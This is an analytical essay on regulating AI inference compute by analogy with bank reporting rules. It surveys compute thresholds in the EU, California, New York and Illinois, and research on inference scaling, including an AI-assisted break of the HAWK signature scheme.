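# Governing AI capability bought at deployment: what financial monitoring teaches about metering, thresholds, structuring and privacy

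## Background: training compute, inference compute and the bank reporting model

Governments that regulate advanced AI mostly decide which models need scrutiny by how much computation ("compute") went into training them. But users can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute to run it, and the main AI laws set no limit or reporting threshold for that use. Proposals for closing this gap borrow from banking, where the law requires private firms to identify their customers and report large or suspicious transactions to the state.

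An attack that the AI company Anthropic announced in July 2026 gives an idea of what such spending can buy. Its target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for checking that a message or website comes from its supposed sender). HAWK was a candidate in a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened in 2022 for signatures meant to withstand even quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, with usage costing roughly $100,000.

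The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was no expert in lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures on which HAWK is built, and mostly managed the project, for example by advising on how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, reading the literature, running experiments and exchanging messages. One copy dropped the key idea, which was to use a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, as infeasible, and a second found a way to make it work. Mathematicians had already proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but not whether anyone could find one. Using it cuts the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's small 256 version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old security. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers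 withdrew it on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

Nobody was using HAWK, and finding such flaws is what the competition is for. Still, very little of this would show up under a law about training. The money went on running a model that already existed, so whatever duties Anthropic owed for having trained Mythos Preview were the same after the 60 hours as before. An outside customer who spent $100,000 attacking a cipher in daily use would have owed no report on account of the amount, and neither would the company selling the usage. (How much of the credit belongs to the money and how much to the model is an empirical matter that one case can't settle.)

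### Tokens, FLOP and two kinds of seller

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often only part of a word. Companies that sell access to models bill by the token, usually at a price per million, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. On a hard problem, a model writes far more than its user reads, because its reasoning, discarded drafts and messages to other copies are also output as tokens. Anthropic's July announcement included a second result, a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That run produced a billion output tokens and also cost roughly $100,000, or about a hundredth of a cent per output token.

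The unit in AI law is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares a count of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's rating in FLOP per second is like the car's speed.

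Training compute is the total calculation used to build a model. Published estimates often count only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, and leave out test runs and later refinements. Legislators have tended to count more. Inference compute is the calculation used to run the finished model on a task. A single request takes vastly less compute than a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, so its total inference compute over its life can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

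The two scales are far apart for a single buyer. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two FLOP for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. If a model uses a trillion parameters, which is only a guess at the size of a leading system, a billion tokens take 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Allowing ten times as much again for everything the model had to read brings the total to around 2 × 10^22. That is 1/500 of the lowest training threshold in the table below and 1/5,000 of the American ones. A regulator who wanted to notice purchases the size of the AES run would therefore need a different threshold, because adding inference to the existing count wouldn't reveal them.

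Customers can buy inference in two ways, and the seller learns different things in each. A compute provider is a cloud company that rents out chips by the hour. Customers load whatever software and models they like, and the provider knows how many chips they rented and for how long, but usually not what the chips were working on. A model provider runs the model itself and sells access by the token, so all questions and answers pass through its own machines. Google both rents out chips and sells tokens from its Gemini models, so it may have a detailed record of one customer's use and little more than a rental bill for another's.

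### Training-compute thresholds in law, December 2026

Lawmakers chose training compute for practical reasons. Building a leading model requires a great deal of it, a developer can estimate the amount before starting, and a regulator can check it afterwards. Because a training run of that size costs millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes these advantages but recommends using the threshold as a filter to identify models that need a closer look, because compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

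The first compute threshold came in Executive Order 14,110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office. A more recent Trump order sets up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" but gives no compute figure. It lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models are covered, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The European Union and three American states now have binding thresholds.

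Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The count includes compute used to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not compute used after deployment. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents and access to models, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The threshold dates from 2023 and looks low. In April, Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to cross it, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update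 but the Commission had not committed to one.

California set a threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate bill, 2026) repeats the Californian definition almost word for word and puts supervision in a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which oversees the state's banks. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).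 Illinois followed on 6 July, and its act takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Instrument | Training compute above | What crossing the line brings | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | In force; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Ansari; European Commission |
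| US Executive Order 14,110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked | Ansari |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports; safety incidents reported within 15 days | In effect since 1 January 2026 | AGORA; National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
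| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Crowell & Moring; Morrison Foerster |

Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP so far, though Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state thresholds could change, because California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definition of a frontier model needs updating. They could also be overturned, since a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

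None of the five instruments imposes a duty based on the quantity of inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, makes this point about the EU act, the Biden order and Britain's non-statutory code, and the same is true of the California and New York laws. The two state laws come a little closer, because they require a large developer to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The HAWK work was internal use, so it might have fed into such an assessment. California, whose law was already in effect, would then have received the company's opinion about risk, but no figure for tokens or dollars.

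### The Bank Secrecy Act

Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI* recounts that Washington had regulated banks heavily since the Great Depression, but began monitoring who used them for illicit purposes only with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The act made banks watch for such use on the government's behalf, a job they are well placed to do because they carry out the transactions. Banks must keep records, most of them for five years, so that investigators can reconstruct what a customer did. They must also know who their customers are. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, added fuller identification programmes, and a bank now collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number before it opens a personal account. These checks are the core of know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

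Banks then send two kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything seems wrong. The suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on judgement. Software or a member of staff notices activity that doesn't fit the customer, an investigator at the bank looks into it, and if it may be criminal the bank files a report without telling the customer. Each report makes up for a weakness in the other. Customers may try to avoid a CTR by splitting up their cash, for example by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Thursday. This is called structuring, and it is a federal crime that a bank can report in a SAR. Judgement about what is suspicious varies from bank to bank, so the CTR adds a rule that is the same for all of them.

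### Why finance and inference invite comparison

Policy researchers were applying the banking model to AI before there was much concern about inference. Ansari credits Egan and Heim with arguing that the US government should require compute providers to run know-your-customer schemes for advanced AI development, and Heim and colleagues with a broader proposal that providers also keep records and help with verification and enforcement. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies collect information about their customers much as banks do. According to Nover, the proposal was partly meant to stop foreign actors from using American clouds to train large AI models.

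Such a scheme is easy to apply to training, where the customer is large, identifiable and committed to a long job. Inference reaches the same companies as a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by programs, and Ansari complains that nobody has worked out how customer checks and record-keeping would operate there. The comparison with banks is useful here because banks have dealt for half a century with many small transactions, nearly all of them innocent, and with customers who can open a second account or have a friend make a transaction for them.

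Ansari also looks for lessons in drug-safety monitoring and aviation safety reporting. Those systems mostly start from an event, such as a side effect or a near miss. An amount alone triggers a currency report. That kind of trigger suits a risk like the HAWK attack better, because until the model found the flaw there was nothing to report except usage.

The bank reporting model fits inference imperfectly in some ways. A dollar is worth the same at every bank, but a token from a small, cheap model and a token from Mythos Preview provide very different amounts of problem-solving. Large sums of cash also usually end up at a bank, whereas inference can avoid the cloud altogether. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, with no company keeping records, and Ansari accepts that a regime that relied only on the big cloud firms would leave that use ungoverned.

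## How spending on inference raises capability

Customers can spend more on running a finished model by letting it reason longer before it answers, running it many times and keeping the best result, giving it tools and hours to work, or having several copies work together. Researchers call all of this inference scaling. How much it helps varies a lot by problem and depends above all on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

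### Longer reasoning

Providers offer settings, such as "xhigh" and "max", that control how much a model reasons in writing before it answers, and the choice can multiply the cost. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can carry out physics research from start to finish, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $2.79 per task on xhigh and $10.35 on max. The newer GPT-6 Astra averaged $19.21 and $26.91. Costs also vary widely within one setting, because the model may finish quickly or keep going for hours. Half of Astra's tasks on max cost about $15 or less, but one in twenty cost more than $90.

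More reasoning tokens improve a single answer only up to a point. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed models 16,000 reasoning tokens per step because scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, reportedly peak at that level. Any further spending has to go on more steps or more attempts.

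### Many attempts and a way to check them

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model succeeds one time in twenty (p = 0.05), ten tries give a 40 percent chance of at least one success, 50 give 92 percent and 100 give more than 99 percent. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, 100 tries give 63 percent, and it takes 459 to reach 99 percent. Cost rises in step with k. At $10 a try, the one-in-twenty model needs $200 on average for each success. The security company Irregular proposes this figure, the cost per success, as a test of whether a task is economically feasible, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests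 advanced models, and McFadyen works there.)

In practice, a model's tries at a problem aren't independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on 128 mathematics problems that it solves 27 percent of the time on average. The formula predicts that ten tries should produce a right answer 96 percent of the time. The measured figure is 61 percent, because the model solves some problems easily but almost never solves 44 of them, however often it tries. Switching to a second model of similar size gives limited help, since the two mostly get stuck on the same problems.

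Very large numbers of tries turn up right answers that small numbers miss. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, the same model produced at least one right answer to 82.9 percent of the problems with 100 tries per problem and to 98.44 percent with 10,000. The extra 15.5 points took a hundred times the compute.

A pile of 10,000 answers with one right one in it is of little use to someone who can't find the right one. The simplest method is to take a vote and hand in the most common answer, but on these problems voting stays near 43 percent correct even as the share of problems with a right answer somewhere in the pile reaches 98 percent. Iyengar gives a formula for what an imperfect check costs. In the simplest case, the check passes every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user picks at random from whatever passes. However many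 tries the user buys, the chance of ending up with a right answer can't then exceed

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If a model answers correctly one time in twenty and a check wrongly passes 5 percent of its bad answers, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is at most 51 percent, however many attempts the model makes. Cutting the check's error rate to 1 percent raises that ceiling to 84 percent, and cutting it to 0.1 percent raises it to 98 percent. So a buyer with a poor check gains more by improving it than by paying for more attempts. Using several AI judges doesn't reliably lower the error rate, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

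Heavy spending on inference is much more useful in fields where answers have a clear pass-or-fail check. Tests can check software, a proof-checking program can check a formal proof, and trying a recovered password shows whether it works. Legal arguments and medical opinions have no check of that kind.

### Long runs with tools

An AI agent is a model running in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, perhaps for many hours. The accumulated text soon exceeds what the model can read at once, so the software around it replaces older material with a summary, a technique called compaction. Unlike a one-shot answer, a long run can recover from a mistake made halfway through.

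Until late 2025, paying for very long runs brought little benefit, because models lost track of what they were doing and stopped improving. AISI and Irregular found that this had changed, at least in cybersecurity, when they tested recent models on private task sets with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Models released in November 2025 could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, and always less than $60. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that the supporting software may account for some of the improvement.

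McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens elsewhere. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added earlier AISI data on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five separate times under each set of conditions.

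The researchers deliberately used three simple techniques: larger token budgets, compaction, and permission to submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was right, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. More elaborate methods might do better, so the results are best read as a lower bound.

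| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs done by typing commands to a computer | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
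| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets that testers already allow there. AISI's summary of its work on this subject, *More compute, more capability*, reports an improvement of about 25 percent on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

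Cybersecurity showed the most consistent growth. On 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice system, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. (McFadyen and colleagues count a model as levelling off if its recent progress is less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens.) Five models had up to 100 million tokens each for The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps to complete. Three were still improving at the end, the oldest had stalled early, and the newest, a version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole exercise, and no model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

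Letting models try again raised scores on all five of the main benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. Telling them whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it raised the gain from further submissions from 9 points to 25. But models often stopped producing new answers before they had used their budget. On three of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer and the software stopped it. A model given a budget of 30 million tokens may therefore leave most of it unused.

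The same token budget can also be used for one long run or several short ones. Splitting the budget into ten runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent, but on FrontierMath only from 63 to 65 percent, because each attempt needs millions of tokens before it makes progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath it made three of them worse.

Newer models get more out of a large budget overall, mostly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. Their token savings on tasks that older models could already do are smaller and less consistent. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models on AISI's cybersecurity exercises had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours.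 With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Anyone who tested those models only on the smaller budget would have greatly underestimated the capability available to a well-funded customer.

### The log rule

AISI found that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose by about the same amount every time it doubled the token budget. Written as a formula, that is

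success = a + b · log2(tokens)

where b is the gain from one doubling and a sets the starting level. AISI offers an illustration that supplies numbers for both: a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time on 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent on 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million is 25 times as much, or about 4.64 doublings, so each doubling is worth 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points. Measuring tokens in millions, a comes to about −0.4.

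| Tokens per attempt | Predicted success | Extra tokens for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | – |
| 4 million | 10.4% | 2 million |
| 8 million | 15.8% | 4 million |
| 16 million | 21.2% | 8 million |
| 32 million | 26.5% | 16 million |
| 64 million | 31.9% | 32 million |

Each row doubles the number of tokens and adds 5.4 points. If this pattern continued, the model would need roughly 650 million tokens to reach 50 percent and about 31 billion to reach 80 percent.

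The formula for independent tries gives a much higher estimate, a 72 percent chance of success for someone who used the 50 million tokens on 25 separate attempts at 5 percent each. But this estimate has the problem Iyengar found in mathematics. An average of 5 percent over a set of tasks usually means that the model can do a few of them fairly often and most of them not at all, and repeating short attempts doesn't help with the tasks it can't do.

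It is less clear why the log rule should hold. One simple explanation is that each task requires some minimum number of tokens, and that in a mixed set of tasks these minimums are spread fairly evenly on a log scale. Each doubling of tokens then puts roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a mathematical model in which solving a problem is a partly random search through a network of learned skills.

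The log rule describes averages over the tested range. It can't hold indefinitely, since success can't pass 100 percent, and for a single task the curve may look more like a step. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, lists the log rule and a power law as two common patterns in a review of ways to measure capability. Under a power law, each doubling of spending multiplies the score by a constant. Some tasks may follow neither pattern. Extra training can partly replace spending on inference. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute for the same capability.

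### Longer jobs need more tokens

The log rule is about spending more on the same tasks. AISI also compared tasks of different lengths, using 78 of its cybersecurity exercises and 211 software tasks from METR. For each one it took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is a power law:

tokens ≈ c · (human time)^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

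If the exponent β is 1, a job that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent ten times as many tokens. If β is 0.7, it takes five times as many. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These grow much faster than the exponent allows, since an hour is 60 times as long as a minute but a million is 1,000 times a thousand, so they are a rough guide at most. The scatter around the trend is also wide.

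Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of the growth in tokens per task comes from people giving AI larger tasks, so that growth doesn't by itself show that spending more makes a model more capable. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, suggests comparing what the AI costs with what a person would charge for the same work. If the two rise in proportion, the agent is doing more work at the same efficiency. Inference scaling in the strict sense starts when the AI's cost rises faster than the person's, because the buyer is then pushing the model towards the limit of what it can do.

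Redwood guesses that in fields where answers are easy to check, there may be a wide range in which eight times the compute only doubles the length of task a model can complete. Its charts use made-up data, so this is a guess, but the distinction between spending on a large volume of work and spending on a hard problem seems right, and it matters when interpreting a bill. A company that spends $100,000 on tokens to move an old billing system to a new programming language buys the same quantity of inference as a customer who spends $100,000 on one hard problem in cryptography, but only the customer is trying to get the model to do something it can't do cheaply.

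### Teams of agents

Agents that share notes may get past problems that stop a single agent. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to organize a fixed budget of 100 agents, each working for 12 hours. The agents worked alone, as one team sharing a message board, or as ten teams of ten. When they worked alone or in ten teams, only the best result counted. All used a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 long, automatically scored tasks that ranged from speeding up chip software to writing formal proofs.

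Ten teams of ten agents usually did best. They beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks, and did 27 percent better on average across all 12. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where the researchers tested one.

The explanation is statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n samples is roughly

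μ + σ · √(2 ln n)

A buyer can therefore gain by raising the average or by drawing more samples, but the gain from more samples grows very slowly. The best of 10 draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 only about 2.5. On a task of classifying points in a network, a lone agent averaged 52 points with a standard deviation of 12, while a team of ten averaged 79 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of ten teams should then score about 92 points, and the best of 100 lone agents about 82. The actual gap was somewhat larger. One enormous team has a high average but counts as a single draw, so it gains nothing from repeated sampling.

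On that task, a lone agent gained almost nothing by working longer, averaging 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same cost, scored 5.4 points higher. Teams did worse when one agent was in charge of the others.

This evidence comes from tasks with a scorer that an agent can consult at any time. On questions that require several steps of reasoning over documents, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat teams of five different designs when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. It attributes many of the reported gains from teamwork to the extra tokens that teams use. Wang and colleagues also held the budget fixed but still found a benefit from teamwork, so the difference probably lies in the tasks, though nobody seems to have tested both kinds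 of task under one design.

Wang and colleagues also compared their teams with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal dollar cost. Teams of the small Qwen model beat five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. On one of these, a formal mathematics task, a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol beat a single Qwen team, but five such runs cost as much as eight teams, whose best result was 52.0 points against 47.9 for the five runs. So for some tasks whose results can be checked well, a customer can use enough copies of a cheaper model instead of the best one, and the Qwen model runs on hardware that a customer can rent.

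### Where extra spending buys little

Larger token budgets barely raised scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. When AISI increased the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, about 600 times as much, scores rose by 0.3 points. All six models had levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens.

Letting a model answer several times raised its HealthBench score by 14 points, and nearly all of the gain came from the first three answers. The study counted each model's best answer, as graded by an AI judge against criteria written by doctors. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A patient without the doctors' criteria would have trouble picking out the good answer.

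Agents can also spend heavily without making progress. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software tasks that human experts had rated for difficulty. Harder tasks generally used more tokens, but the link was loose. Of the tasks that should take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task that should take over an hour. The most expensive runs consisted largely of repetition, and higher spending was associated with lower accuracy. A very large token count may mean only that an agent has been repeating itself.

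Some problems are too hard for any budget that people have tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) set five models to work on 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt at each and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. Astra's other 66 attempts reached the limit without a verified result, which comes to nearly $20,000 for nothing. (It did disprove one more conjecture at a cost of $405, which was over the limit and so didn't count. A slightly richer buyer would have had three.)

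Improving work that experts have already refined is also expensive. In a second study, METR (2026) ran agents based on several models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with budgets of around $10,000 a run. Two older models made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1 and 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

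METR put the cost of a 1 percent improvement by human contributors at very roughly $2,500, and estimated that its agents were better value than people only up to a spend of somewhere between zero and about $3,000. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures will have changed. In most of the runs, 70 to 90 percent of the money went on chips for experiments rather than on the model's tokens, and this finding is probably more lasting.

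Even on ordinary tasks, the last few points of success cost the most. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long office-style computer tasks, the token cost of one more point rises roughly tenfold as agents approach their best scores.

### Strong results for a few dollars

AI agents often do impressive work without running up a large bill. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring field considerably longer. Each AI agent tried every problem once, with web access, no hints and no limit on tokens.

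| Model | Problems solved, of 50 | Total tokens (millions) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 1,026 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 972 | $312 at list prices |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost $2.33 each and took about 750,000 tokens per problem, nearly all of which it read rather than wrote. It failed one problem, which no other model solved either. It had at first appeared to get several others wrong, but the contributors checked and found that the errors were in their own solutions.

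These were calculations with a definite answer, mostly variations on published work. Chandra and colleagues stress that finding a good question is a separate skill, which current agents lack. The $27 average in *FrontierPhysics* suggests that research with less guidance costs more, but that is still tiny compared with the $100,000 spent on breaking HAWK.

The models that used more tokens mostly solved fewer problems. DeepSeek's model used 27 times as many tokens as Astra and solved little more than half as many problems. Total cost is no better a guide, because the two weakest models had the lowest and highest totals. These comparisons are between models of different quality, and for any one model on a fixed set of checkable tasks, more spending usually does bring more success. Someone who sees only the amount spent, without knowing the model or the task, can infer much less. Sometimes even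 the amount is misleading. Chandra and colleagues ran GLM on a flat-rate subscription and paid $180 for two full rounds of testing that would have cost $683 at the per-token price.

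## What training-compute thresholds miss and what they still catch

A training-compute threshold works as a filter only while training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. In February 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought) that inference scaling was weakening that link and might make governance by threshold unworkable. Much of the later work on the question responds to his essay.

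### Ord's argument

Ord starts from earlier estimates of how far training and inference can replace each other. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson had studied several ways of trading one for the other in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, published in 2023. The amounts vary by technique and by field, but as a rule of thumb a developer can save one order of magnitude of training compute by spending one to two more orders on inference. Put the other way round, ten times the inference is worth between three and ten times the training. Ord picks a value inside that range:

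effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual inference (four orders of magnitude), the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. The model now performs like one trained well above both the EU and US thresholds, but its official training count hasn't changed.

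Doing this for every request would be too expensive for anyone, but it isn't necessary. Ord expects that people would at first apply a very large factor, perhaps 100,000, to a few important tasks.

Ord acknowledges a weak point in the argument, which is that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the compute would probably waste most of it. Ord thought that labs were pushing the plateaus back quickly, and cited OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini on a puzzle benchmark while scores were still rising. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two models were trained differently, so some of the gain between them did not come from inference.

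Regulators could close the gap by adding inference to the count, but Ord sees a difficulty here too. Current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and a developer knows whether its model is over the threshold before anyone uses it. If inference counted, the same model would be under the threshold for a customer who asks one question and over it for a customer who runs it for a week. The law would then regulate uses, and the person who crossed the threshold might be a customer the developer knows nothing about.

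Currency transaction reports already work like that, though, since a customer's cash triggers them. Ord's point is a good reason to keep inference out of a training threshold, but it gives little reason to avoid a separate rule about use.

Eight months later, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) used the same arithmetic but reached a milder conclusion, that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be the ones with the most training, and regulators needn't abandon the threshold. The later version also describes a kind of misuse that gets easier. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers and can spend heavily on each, so more models become good enough for the purpose.

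### Checking the exchange rate

In August 2026 Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested the argument against public data. MIRI's governance team wants an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the ban would achieve much less if developers could make up for less training with more inference. Ruiloba Portilla matched published benchmark runs with estimates of each model's training compute, sorted the runs by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each token range. The four main benchmarks cover graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and reasoning over long documents.

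In every half-year period, scores rose with more tokens and then flattened or fell. Newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks their scores also keep rising up to a larger number of tokens.

Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget, though some of that could reflect other differences, since the models come from different companies and years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison, because they were released on the same day and differ about ninefold in training compute. The larger model did better at every token budget. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more per token, probably because the tasks were already within its reach.

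To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Saving one order of magnitude of training therefore took 14.4 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of inference (the base-10 logarithm of 14.4 is 1.16). From these numbers, Ruiloba Portilla gives about 1.4 orders, possibly because "14 times" was mistaken for "1.4 orders". That figure agrees almost exactly with Ord's estimate that one order of inference replaces 0.7 orders of training, since 1/1.4 is about 0.71. The token counts instead imply about 0.86, which makes inference a better substitute for training than either author suggests.

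The table applies the range of estimates to Ord's example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| Orders of training replaced by one order of inference | Where the figure comes from | With 10,000× inference, performs like | Inference needed to match 10^25 | Inference needed to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Low end of the 2023 estimates | 10^26 FLOP | 100× | 10,000× |
| 0.7 | Ord's formula, and the stated 1.4 | 6 × 10^26 | 27× | 720× |
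| 0.86 | The GPQA token counts | 3 × 10^27 | 14× | 210× |
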